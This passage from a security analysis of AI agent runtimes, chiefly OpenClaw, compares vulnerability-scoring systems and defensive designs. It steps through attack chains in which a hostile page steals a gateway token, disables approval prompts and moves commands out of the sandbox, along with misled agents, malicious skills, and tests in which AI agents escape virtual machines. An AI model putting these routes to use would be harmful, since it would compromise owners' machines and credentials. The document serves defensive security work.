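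Conversely, one flaw's score can include harm done by another. MITRE's score of 8.8 for the leaked token assumes that the attacker gains complete control of the gateway. On a gateway that listened only on the loopback address, the attacker got that control through a second flaw, the missing origin check. Someone who fixed only the origin check would have considerably reduced the danger, but their version would still have been listed at 8.8.

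CVSS scores don't fully reflect what an agent is connected to, because High is the top value for each kind of loss. Losses can be rated High both for a gateway on a hobbyist's spare laptop and for one with access to a company's Slack, mail and build servers. Version 3.1 lets an owner mark the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a particular system as especially important, but FIRST points out that this doesn't raise the score of a flaw whose losses are already High.

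Version 4.0 comes closer with two optional metrics, though neither affects the score. Value Density records whether one successful attack yields few resources or many. FIRST's example of a rich target is a central mail server, and a well-connected gateway would also qualify. Recovery records whether a system recovers from an attack by itself, with the user's help, or not at all. It would apply to Ruflo's poisoned memory, which remains after the patch.

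Base scores leave out how the owner has deployed the software. If an attack needs a particular configuration, FIRST tells scorers to assume the software has it. That is sensible for a worst case, but it means PraisonAI's 9.1 applies to a gateway listening on every network interface. An owner whose gateway listens only on the loopback address can change the attack vector to Local, which lowers the score to 7.7. Someone who runs OpenClaw on one machine, with no nodes and no outside access, could fairly rescore the token rotation flaw as Local with Unchanged Scope, which gives 7.8. Few owners do this. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* calls base scores system-agnostic and exists largely to persuade organizations to adjust them.

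CVSS scores don't easily reflect whether a gateway runs as root. FIRST's example of adjusting a score is a network service that normally runs with administrator rights but runs with fewer in one organization, so the analyst lowers the confidentiality, integrity and availability losses from High to Low. The same adjustment would lower the leaked token's score from 8.8 to 6.3. This would be a mistake for an agent runtime, because an ordinary account is enough to read the agent's credentials and the user's files, which is most of what an intruder wants. But if the analyst leaves the losses at High, a gateway gets the same score whether or not it runs as root.

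Some CVSS scores ignore the access an attacker already had. This is more the scorers' fault than the system's, because FIRST's rule counts only the increase in access toward the impact. Read strictly, the rule gives CVE-2026-22172 a much smaller impact than its score of 9.9 suggests, because an attacker needed the gateway's shared secret, which already gives full operator access over HTTP.

### Whether anybody attacks

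In CVSS version 3.1, the temporal metrics multiply the base score by factors for the state of known exploits, the available remedy and confidence in the report. The exploit factor runs from 0.91, when no exploit code exists, to 1, when reliable tools are widely available. A flaw under widespread attack therefore scores at most about 10% higher than an otherwise identical flaw that nobody has exploited.

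Adjusting for public demonstration code and an official fix lowers the leaked token flaw's score from 8.8 to 7.9. The token rotation flaw has a fix and no known exploit, so its score falls from 9.9 to 8.6, which is still higher.

If nobody fills in the exploit maturity metric, CVSS 4.0 calculates the base score as if the flaw were already under attack, which is the worst case. FIRST makes customers responsible for filling in the metric, using information about current attacks that most people who run an agent at home don't have.

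Three other measures address the question more directly:

- The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. The estimate changes daily.
- CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog lists flaws for which the agency has evidence of real attacks. US federal agencies have to fix them by a deadline.
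- Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) leads to a decision, not a number. CISA publishes its answers to three questions, on whether attacks or exploit code exist, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and whether success gives partial or total control of the software. Each organization then adds how much depends on the affected system and decides how soon to act.

They rank the two OpenClaw flaws the other way round from CVSS.

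| Measure | CVE-2026-25253, token leaked by a link | CVE-2026-32922, token rotation |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 base score | 8.8 | 9.9 |
| EPSS | 24.4%, higher than 97.8% of flaws (October 11) | Below 1% |
| CISA's exploited list | No entry in GCVE's copy of the record | Not listed |
| SSVC: exploitation | Proof of concept | None |
| SSVC: automatable | No | No |
| SSVC: technical impact | Total | Total |

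The reversal makes sense because anyone could try the link, whereas exploiting the rotation flaw required already having a credential with operator.pairing.

The figures are not quite current, since OpenCVE last updated its entry at the end of March. Part of that entry is machine-written and should be read with care. It contains a claim that no vendor fix exists, followed directly by a recommendation to install the version that contains the fix.

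An EPSS of 24.4% is high, since most flaws score close to zero. It means a roughly one in four chance that someone will be seen trying the attack in the following month, and it does not measure how much harm a successful attack would do. EPSS probably misses some attacks in this case, because it is trained on attacks that security sensors have observed, and an attack that runs inside the victim's browser against a server on the victim's own computer is hard to observe. A flaw's absence from CISA's list is less reassuring for the same reason. It means only that the agency lacks evidence of exploitation.

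CISA made its SSVC assessment of the leaked token on February 3, two days after the record appeared. In October, GCVE's copy of the record still showed that assessment next to an EPSS figure from the same week, so readers could mistake the three eight-month-old SSVC answers for current ones.

Ranking these flaws matters little to someone with a single OpenClaw installation, because one update fixes them all. It matters to an organization with hundreds of systems and a limited number of people to update them. Such an organization should normally fix a flaw with a high EPSS score on a machine full of credentials before one with a CVSS score of 9.9 that requires an account it hasn't issued to anyone.

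### OWASP's score for AI agents

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), a project of the software security nonprofit OWASP, tries to include the agent itself in the score. In its 2025 drafts, the scorer rates ten traits of an agent, such as autonomy, tool access and persistent memory, at 0, 0.5 or 1 each. The sum, from 0 to 10, is averaged with the CVSS base score, and the result is multiplied by a factor for the state of known exploits.

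The ten ratings are useful because they make the scorer consider what the agent can do on its own and what it remembers, which CVSS ignores. An organization that fills them in will learn something about its agents whatever the final score.

The arithmetic is less convincing because averaging lowers the score of any flaw whose base score exceeds the agent's total. A fairly powerful agent might have a total of 7, which drops the token rotation flaw from 9.9 to 8.45 before the last factor. A flaw in an agent runtime is then rated less severe than the same flaw in an ordinary server. The traits also describe the agent rather than the flaw, so all flaws in one installation get the same total. Averaging therefore keeps their order but halves the differences between their scores. The leaked token would score 7.9, and the gap between the two flaws would shrink from 1.1 points to 0.55.

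These drafts don't help an owner decide which of two OpenClaw flaws to fix first, but they are more useful for comparing the same flaw in two different agents. Multiplying by the agent's total, or reporting it separately as CVSS 4.0 does with Value Density, would avoid lowering the score. Later versions of the project may have changed the method.

### 470 advisories and 24 audit findings

Suwansathit and colleagues divide 470 OpenClaw advisories, dated January 31 to April 15, 2026, into three waves: 73 up to February 16, 150 in the last twelve days of February, and 247 after that. They sort the advisories by the part of OpenClaw each concerns and compare the full set with an earlier count from February.

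| Part of OpenClaw | February | April | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway's WebSocket interface | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Adapters for messaging services | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules on which commands may run | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Passing of tool calls to tools | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Agent's context window | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
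| Host operating system | 0 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Connection to the model provider | 0 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Communication between agents | 0 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Total | 190 | 470 | 100% |

In February, the rules on commands had the most advisories. By April, the gateway's count had tripled and overtaken theirs. Of the gateway's 121 advisories, 7 are critical and 47 high, a combined 45%. The proportion rated critical or high is similar at the container boundary, 16 out of 39. Some later passages of the study still use the February numbers, including one that lists 40 gateway advisories with 13 rated high, so figures quoted from the paper can be too low by a factor of three.

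The totals depend on how many people were looking for flaws as well as how many flaws there were. OpenClaw received 1,309 reports from January 10 to April 30, according to the project's own tally, which Steinberger published in a blog post. The maintainers published 535 of them as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports submitted as critical, they published 14 and rejected 95.

Steinberger blames researchers who want a famous project on their record, and gives examples of complaints that amount to an agent running commands or a token holder using the token. The examples are fair. But the maintainers used a trust model they wrote to decide which reports were invalid, and nobody outside the project has published a check of the 95. A stricter model would produce more critical advisories, but probably nowhere near 109.

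In September, OpenClaw published the results of an audit by the security company Trail of Bits. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of OpenClaw's recap, the auditors confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, of which 2 were high severity, 16 medium and 6 low. The maintainers fixed all the actionable issues in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33.

Of the findings, 8% were rated high, while 45% of the gateway's spring advisories were rated high or critical. That difference doesn't show a great improvement, though OpenClaw may well have improved.

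The advisories came from anyone who chose to report something over eleven weeks, while one team did the audit in a limited time. The audit was part of Patch the Planet, a program funded by OpenAI that found hundreds of bugs in 19 projects in its first week. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* explains that engineers agree on each engagement with the maintainers beforehand and review findings before passing them on. This review is needed because AI models produce plausible false alarms along with real flaws, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). OpenClaw's maintainers also filtered reports from the public, but only after receiving them.

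The maintainers had also fixed hundreds of flaws before the audit, so the auditors could not find those. The study counted advisories, while the audit counted vulnerabilities, and its 24 vulnerabilities correspond to 27 private advisories. ClawBeat gives the audit's ratings as words, without scores or vectors, so it isn't clear that a "high" from Trail of Bits means what a "high" in the spring did.

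The kinds of flaw are easier to compare than the numbers. ClawBeat lists permissions lost when a request passed through several steps, parts of the program that used different names for the same thing, checks on one resource followed by the use of another, and some long-running tasks that kept access after the owner had revoked it. These closely resemble the missing comparisons that the maintainers repaired one at a time in March and April. Auditing the same parts of an April version and a September version with the same method and scale could measure how much had changed, but nobody has published such a comparison.

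## Designs that reduce the attack surface

Developers can make an agent runtime safer by restricting who can reach the control channel and limiting what anyone who reaches it can do. Owners can do part of both through the runtime's settings and by choosing where to install it. Every measure has a drawback, usually that the runtime becomes less convenient to use.

### A control channel without a network port

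A runtime that serves one person on one computer doesn't need a network port. Programs on the same machine can connect to it through a Unix socket, which is a special file, or a named pipe on Windows. The operating system checks permissions before allowing a connection, so only the owner's account can connect.

Running an agent runtime without a listening network port closes more attack routes than any other single measure. Other computers cannot connect to it, and neither can web pages, because a script can open a WebSocket only to a host name and port. Cross-site WebSocket hijacking, DNS rebinding and password guessing from a browser tab all fail before the runtime receives anything.

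Programs running under the owner's account can still connect, including any command the agent starts under that account. Developers also have to set the permissions correctly. Some older Unix systems ignored the permissions on the socket, so it is safer to put the socket in a folder that only the owner can open. On Windows, other computers can reach a named pipe through file sharing unless the program refuses remote clients.

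The main drawback is losing the browser dashboard. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* describes one port that serves the control channel, the Control UI and small web pages written by the agent. Moving all three to a socket would mean replacing the Control UI with a desktop app, and phones would need some kind of tunnel to reach the gateway.

OpenClaw's preferred setup for remote access keeps the gateway listening only on the loopback address. Tailscale, a service that joins a person's devices in a private encrypted network, forwards connections to the gateway, and OpenClaw can then accept the user's Tailscale identity in place of a token. According to the documentation, this assumes that the gateway's machine is trustworthy, so owners who run untrusted code there should still require the token.

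By default, a gateway in a container listens on all of the container's interfaces, but it won't start that way without authentication. This requirement would have prevented the worst of the open channels described earlier. The host's ordinary firewall settings may not protect published ports, because Docker forwards them through its own rules.

### Lists of accepted origins and host names

A runtime with a web dashboard listens on a port, so it needs to restrict which pages can connect. Checking the Origin header against a fixed list stops cross-site WebSocket hijacking, and checking the Host header against a fixed list stops DNS rebinding.

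OpenClaw's fix for ClawJacked extended the origin check to browser connections labeled as other kinds of client, according to Miggo's *GHSA jmmg jqc7 5qf4*, a copy of the project's advisory. Owners who serve the Control UI beyond the loopback address must now either list its accepted origins or give the gateway's public address, which OpenClaw then uses as the list.

Neither list stops a program outside the browser, because such a program can set any header. A hostile script on an accepted page also passes. OpenClaw's agent writes web pages, and someone who misleads the agent could have it include such a script. The documentation therefore advises owners to treat those pages as untrusted and not to serve them from the same origin as anything privileged.

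The owner needs to update the lists whenever they add a domain name or a proxy. Two settings avoid this work but weaken the check. A wildcard accepts every origin, while a fallback compares Origin with Host, which gives up the protection against rebinding. OpenClaw put the word "dangerously" in the fallback setting's name. OpenClaw describes rebinding in general as the concern of the gateway's deployer, so an owner with a proxy would do well to have it reject unknown host names.

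### A random secret for every client

OpenClaw's setup program now generates a token even for a gateway on the loopback address, and the gateway refuses WebSocket connections if no login method is configured. It also rejects secrets that are blank, copied from placeholders in the documentation, or set to "undefined" or "null", which faulty scripts tend to write where a value is missing.

The security audit, a command that checks an installation's settings, warns about secrets shorter than 24 characters. Length is only a rough guide to a secret's strength, because a 24-character song lyric may be in a list of common phrases.

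A random token keeps out strangers on the network, hostile pages and, if the file that stores it is private, other accounts on a shared computer. It doesn't help once someone has stolen it, and the agent's own commands can often read the file. Using one takes little effort, since the owner copies the token to each client once and again when replacing it. Some owners still skip it. Mintlify's *Security Guide* for OpenClaw shows how to turn authentication off for local development on the loopback address, which leaves the origin check as the main protection against hostile pages.

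OpenClaw has also addressed the problem of proxies making every outside connection look local. The gateway now rejects requests forwarded by a proxy on the same machine if that proxy is not on the list of trusted proxies. Owners setting up a proxy will first see an error message, which is inconvenient but safer than a proxy that immediately works for everyone.

### Limits on guessing, including local guesses

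The ClawJacked script could guess hundreds of passwords a second because the gateway exempted local connections from its limit on password attempts. OpenClaw removed the exemption for browsers. Other local programs are still never locked out, which is sensible because any program on the computer could otherwise lock the owner out by deliberately sending wrong passwords.

Instead, the gateway delays its replies after repeated local failures. OpenClaw acknowledges that this won't stop an attacker who opens many connections at once, because the gateway checks each password before delaying its reply. Such an attacker is already running programs on the machine and usually has easier options than guessing the password.

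For browsers, the gateway counts failures separately for each origin, so a hostile site can't lock out the real dashboard. However, a domain owner can create any number of subdomains, each with its own allowance. The limit is therefore a backup to the origin check and would be weak on its own.

A limit on failed logins also has to cover every way of logging in. An attacker could avoid OpenClaw's limit by presenting fake device tokens while guessing the shared password, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-41333* (2026). The maintainers fixed this in version 2026.3.31, about five weeks after ClawJacked. Counting all wrong guesses at each secret, regardless of the login method, would have prevented the bypass.

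Rate limits matter mainly where a person chose the secret, and even then they don't protect the most common passwords.

### Approval by a person, away from the request

A runtime can refuse every new device until the owner approves it, so an attacker can't connect with only a guessed password or stolen token. The approval prompt can appear in a desktop app, on a previously paired phone or in a terminal on the machine itself. The approval must use a different path from the request, which it did not in ThisBash, the attack on Claude through a browser extension.

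Since its ClawJacked fix, OpenClaw no longer silently pairs browser clients other than the Control UI. It still automatically approves direct local connections, but now excludes those that appear to have passed through a proxy or that reach the machine through its private network address. The HTTP interfaces require only the shared secret, not pairing approval.

The measure requires someone to be present to approve each new device, which interrupts them every time. E2B's *openclaw gateway*, a cloud company's guide to running OpenClaw on its servers, avoids this with a script that waits for a device's approval request and approves the first one in the queue. The token still keeps out people who don't have it, but the approval step adds no protection, since anyone with the token can be first in the queue.

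People also approve requests without reading them. If both devices show the same short code, as in Bluetooth pairing, the owner can compare the codes before approving.

### Server addresses that nobody can change silently

A client should tie each token to the address it belongs to, as OpenClaw's Control UI has done since the fixes for the attack that stole its token through a link. OpenClaw also restricts which gateway addresses its agent may name. Suwansathit and colleagues compare this restriction with the long-standing rule that websites should redirect visitors only to addresses on a fixed list.

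An attacker who controls the network can send a client to the wrong machine even if the address is correct. OpenClaw lets a client store the fingerprint of the gateway's encryption certificate, so that the client connects only to the server holding that certificate. OpenClaw still accepts unencrypted connections to private addresses, but pairing a phone that way requires the owner to opt in.

This requires some retyping when an owner moves to another gateway, and a new fingerprint when the certificate changes. It protects the token in transit but does not stop a hostile page from connecting to the genuine gateway.

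### One authorization check for every request

Suwansathit and colleagues propose a single checkpoint to replace the comparisons that OpenClaw's maintainers added one at a time in the spring. Each request would have to include a record of who started it.

OpenClaw already has a small part of this. Agents in different sessions can message each other, and the runtime used to store these messages as if the user had typed them. An attacker who misled one agent could then instruct another with the user's authority. The runtime now labels each message as coming from an external user, another session or the system, and adds a note for the model when the source is another session. The model can ignore that note, but an authorization function could use the same label to refuse the request.

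The shared check would stop limited accounts from gaining rights through a forgotten route. It should refuse any request without the caller's scopes. It would not stop an intruder who already has an administrator's token.

This measure requires developers to rewrite every route, and plugins that call the old code may stop working. A mistake in the shared function would also affect the whole gateway. Owners can't make this change themselves, but they can issue fewer limited-access credentials, which leaves fewer accounts for an attacker to promote.

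### Approval rules and sandbox settings out of the agent's reach

Suwansathit and colleagues argue that changing approval rules remotely should require "a separate, higher-trust protocol." OpenClaw has partly done this by letting only administrators change a node's rules, but their requests still use the same control channel as everything else.

A stricter design would keep the rules in a file that the gateway can read but not write. The file would belong to another account, and the owner would change it by logging in to the machine. Neither the agent nor a web page with a stolen token could then turn off the prompts or move commands out of the sandbox. The same protection should cover OpenClaw's three "dangerously" settings that relax the checks on its Docker sandbox.

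The answers to approval prompts need the separate path too, because an intruder with a stolen administrator token could otherwise approve each command individually.

With this design, an intruder could still read chats, send messages and run whatever the rules already allow. It would also annoy owners, because the option to always allow a command works by adding it to the rules. Without that option, the same prompt returns until the owner edits the file. One compromise would be to accept stricter rules from anywhere but looser ones only at the machine, so that an owner away from home could still block commands from a phone.

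### Permissions checked again during long tasks

An agent's task can run for hours, during which the owner may revoke the access of the person or device that started it. Let G be the scopes in a grant and P(t) the scopes that the person behind the grant holds at time t. The runtime should allow an action at time t only if the scope it needs is in G ∩ P(t). A runtime that checks only at the start of the task keeps using P(0), and the summer audit of OpenClaw found long-running tasks that kept their access this way.

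Revoking access should also affect tasks that are already running. If a colleague's helper program starts a task with operator.write at 9:00 and the owner revokes that access at 9:10, a tool call at 9:11 should fail. One of OpenClaw's newer features follows this rule. When a trusted plugin gives someone remote access to the Control UI, the gateway limits the session to rights that the grant includes and the person currently has. The browser receives no reusable token, and revoking the grant also stops any work still running under it.

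Rechecking permissions during a task stops an intruder from keeping access after the owner revokes it, but it does not prevent damage done before the owner notices. It can also leave work unfinished. An agent that loses access while moving a folder may leave half the files in each place, so the runtime should record where it stopped.

### Short-lived credentials outside the agent's process

Li and colleagues recommend putting a secret in an agent's context only when the agent needs it. A small separate program, running under its own account, can hold the API keys. The agent sends its requests to that program, which adds the key and passes them to the outside service. Commands the agent runs then have no keys to read, whereas commands in Ruflo's container did.

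Skills are another reason to reduce the attack surface, because they run with the agent's access. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba et al., 2026) cites a Cisco finding that 26% of about 31,000 public agent skills had at least one vulnerability.

An intruder who controls the agent can use the separate program for as long as the attack lasts, but can't take the keys. The program can also limit which services the intruder reaches and how much they spend. The owner has to maintain one more program, with a rule for every service the agent uses.

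Short lifetimes also limit how long a thief can use a stolen gateway token, although a one-hour lifetime wouldn't have stopped depthfirst's attack, which took milliseconds. Long tasks need a way to renew short-lived tokens, and the secret that renews them has to be out of the agent's reach. Where services issue only permanent keys, the owner can at least replace them regularly.

### A dedicated account without root

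If the runtime has its own user account, commands it starts can't read the owner's documents, SSH keys or browser profile. The account should not belong to the Docker group or have password-free sudo, because either effectively gives it root access. Running the agent's commands under a separate account keeps them from reading the gateway's token.

With this design, the owner has to share or copy each folder the agent needs, such as a documents folder it is supposed to tidy. This will disappoint people who installed an agent to work across their whole computer.

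The boundary between accounts also depends on the operating system's kernel, and AI has made kernel flaws much easier to find. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes a run in October in which OpenAI's agents found 948 separate flaws in the latest Linux kernel and used each to turn an ordinary account into root. The run cost about $1,279 per exploit. OpenAI now considers a low-privileged account on an unpatched system "functionally equivalent to root access for a well-resourced threat actor." When the ten-day project ended, the kernel's developers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws in the main version. Installing updates promptly was therefore necessary but not enough at that point. However, OpenAI kept the exploits to itself and has been reporting the flaws.

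### Containers and virtual machines

OpenClaw's Docker sandbox confines the agent's commands, but the gateway manages it from outside, so a gateway administrator can turn it off. Running the whole gateway inside a virtual machine adds a boundary that the administrator can't turn off from the gateway. An intruder who controls the gateway can then take over the virtual machine but still needs another flaw to reach the owner's computer. This also solves the Docker socket problem, because the gateway can have its own Docker daemon inside the virtual machine.

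The host's Docker socket must stay outside the agent's isolated environment. The owner should share one project folder, not the home directory, since broad shared folders can undo the isolation. Suwansathit and colleagues also advise starting the agent's containers without network access and allowing only the connections a task needs.

An intruder who gets into a virtual machine can reach whatever the owner has put inside it, including the gateway's keys and the accounts they open. Virtual machines also use more memory than ordinary programs, and an agent inside one can't operate the owner's desktop applications.

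Containers are the weaker choice because they share the host's kernel, so an attacker can escape them through the kind of flaw OpenAI's agents found. Extra privileges increase the risk. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* describes a flaw, patched in July, that an AI system found in rarely examined kernel code. The flaw let a process with network administration rights gain root, and many privileged containers have those rights.

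Two kinds of software further separate the agent from the host's kernel. gVisor itself handles most of a container's requests to the operating system, so fewer reach that kernel. Amazon's Firecracker runs very small virtual machines with few features to attack. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent repeatedly escaped from an ordinary virtual machine but failed to escape from Firecracker.

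Firecracker's protection has limits too. In October 2026, the security researcher Paulos Yibelo used a flaw called PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) to run code as root on a host from inside a Firecracker virtual machine. According to iTnews, the flaw was in the host kernel's networking code, and Yibelo ran Firecracker as root without its jailer, the component that removes its privileges. The researchers took full control of their own machines. On production servers at the hosting company Vercel, they showed only a leak of the host's memory, according to Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*, which found no publicly established malicious use.

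The operator has to update the host's kernel and restart the host to fix PwnEscape, because nothing inside the virtual machine can fix it. The fix entered the main Linux kernel on October 14, though some distributions had yet to ship it, according to Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape*. Scorers disagreed on whether the attacker needs special rights inside the virtual machine. If the attacker does, running the agent without root there would have helped, and doing so takes little effort.

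One of the web pages described earlier was enough to take over a gateway running under the owner's account, but escaping a well-configured virtual machine requires a kernel exploit. The isolation is therefore worth having even though somebody will occasionally break it.

### Which defenses stop which routes

In the table, "Stops" means that the defense, if built correctly, blocks the attack by itself. "Limits" means that it narrows the attack or depends on a person's decision.

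| Defense | Stranger on the network | Hostile web page | Password guessing | Link that steals the token | Limited account | Misled agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private socket, no port | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | No effect | Limits |
| Accepted origins and host names | No effect | Stops | Limits | Limits | No effect | No effect |
| Random token for every client | Stops | Stops | Stops | No effect | No effect | Limits |
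| Limit on guesses | No effect | No effect | Limits | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Device approval on another path | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect | Limits |
| Fixed server address | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops | No effect | Limits |
| One shared authorization check | Limits | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops | Limits |

The remaining measures are protected settings, repeated scope checks, short-lived credentials, separate accounts and virtual machines. They reduce what an intruder can do after getting in by any of these routes, but they don't prevent the intrusion.

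None of this stops an attacker who persuades the owner to run malware. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a skill in OpenClaw's public registry that posed as a Yahoo Finance tool. Its instructions required the owner to first install another program, which was malware, and the agent would have passed this on as ordinary setup advice. An owner who followed it would have run the malware in their own terminal, where the runtime's rules don't apply. The study recommends reviewing and signing skills before the registry distributes them, and labeling their text as third-party so that the model doesn't mistake it for the owner's.

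### Replaying the stolen-token attack

The attack depthfirst built in January is worth replaying because it worked end to end and passed through most of these layers. The victim's gateway listened only on the loopback address.

| Step | What happened | What would have ended it there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The victim opened a hostile page, which opened a link to the Control UI | A private socket, because there would have been no web dashboard to open |
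| 2 | The Control UI took the attacker's server for its gateway and sent the token | A token tied to the real gateway's address |
| 3 | The hostile page connected to the real gateway | A list of accepted origins |
| 4 | The page logged in as a new device, apparently with automatic approval | A person's approval, given outside the browser |
| 5 | The page turned off the approval prompts | Approval rules on a separate channel |
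| 6 | The page moved the agent's commands out of the container | Sandbox settings on a separate channel |
| 7 | The page ran a command with the rights of the gateway's account | Nothing, but a dedicated account or a virtual machine around the gateway would have contained it |

Defenses that act earlier in an attack leave less exposed. From step 5 onward, the intruder already has administrator access. Protected settings would have kept the intruder off the host but left the victim's chats and message accounts exposed.

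Several common defenses would not have stopped this attack. The token was already long and random, so lengthening it or limiting guesses would not have helped. The requests would have passed a Host header check, because the page connected to the loopback address. A shared authorization check would have approved every request, since the token carried the necessary scopes.

Suwansathit and colleagues' attack chain begins inside the runtime, when something the agent reads misleads it into naming the attacker's server as the gateway. The restriction on addresses stops this attack at its first step. Without that restriction, the protections for settings matter more than the origin check, because an attacker who can reach the gateway can avoid that check by connecting with their own program.

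### What rests on tests and what on reasoning

The protection from random secrets and guessing limits can be calculated from the guessing speed that Oasis Security measured. Origin and host name checks have strong indirect support, because researchers repeatedly took over servers that lacked them and browsers don't let scripts forge the Origin or Host header. Less testing has been published on the repaired versions. For example, The Hacker News confirmed Paperclip's new host name check by reading the source code, which is weaker evidence than a failed attack.

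Most of the evidence on device approval comes from ClawJacked and ThisBash, where it was either absent or failed. The advantages of a private socket follow from how browsers and operating systems work, and I expect few surprises there.

The case for the shared authorization check, the separate channel for settings and repeated scope checks rests on reasoning from attacks and patches. No published experiment compares a runtime that has them with one that doesn't. Li and colleagues present their principles as a framework that still needs empirical validation. They propose a benchmark that would measure, among other things, whether an agent stays within its permissions during realistic tasks.

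Attackers have tested isolation more than anything else on the list. OpenAI's system produced 948 exploits against a standard Linux system and only 21 against an adapted version of Google's hardened test kernel, but the first run cost $1.2 million and the second $32,936. Each exploit on the hardened kernel therefore cost about $1,570, roughly a quarter more than on the standard system. Hardening evidently raised the cost per exploit, but by much less than the exploit counts suggest.

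### When strict defaults lead people to switch protections off

Some people argue for milder defaults because owners may turn strict protections off. Owners install an agent so that it can act without them, and each refused connection or approval prompt leads them to look for a setting that stops the interruptions. That setting may remove far more protection than necessary.

The evidence for this is anecdotal but easy to find. E2B's script approves devices automatically, and Mintlify's guide turns authentication off for local work. By default, OpenClaw itself runs commands without asking. It also has a switch for each of eight messaging services that restores matching senders by changeable names, the weakness behind 13 of its advisories. These examples don't show how many owners use such switches.

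The argument is strongest for approval prompts, which interrupt the owner every time. Li and colleagues want runtimes to reserve them for irreversible, sensitive or uncertain actions, so that people don't learn to click through without reading them. The argument is much weaker for tokens, accepted origins and private sockets, which take a few minutes to set up and then go unnoticed.

Developers can also remove the reason for turning a protection off. Browsers offer their built-in cryptography only to pages served over HTTPS or from the user's own computer, which is presumably why OpenClaw once let owners turn off device identity for the Control UI. The Control UI now includes its own code for creating the device's key, so pairing also works over plain HTTP, and the old switch no longer has any effect. HTTPS is still the better choice because plain HTTP exposes the shared secret to anyone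 listening on the network.

The maintainers took similar care when they stopped accepting Telegram usernames in lists of permitted senders. The change would have locked out people whom owners had already approved, so the maintainers added a repair command that looks up the permanent numeric ID behind each username and rewrites the list.

OpenClaw relies on its security audit for the switches that remain. The audit reports each dangerous setting it recognizes. An owner can suppress a finding, but the audit still reports that suppressions are in force, so the next person to run it knows to check for suppressed findings.
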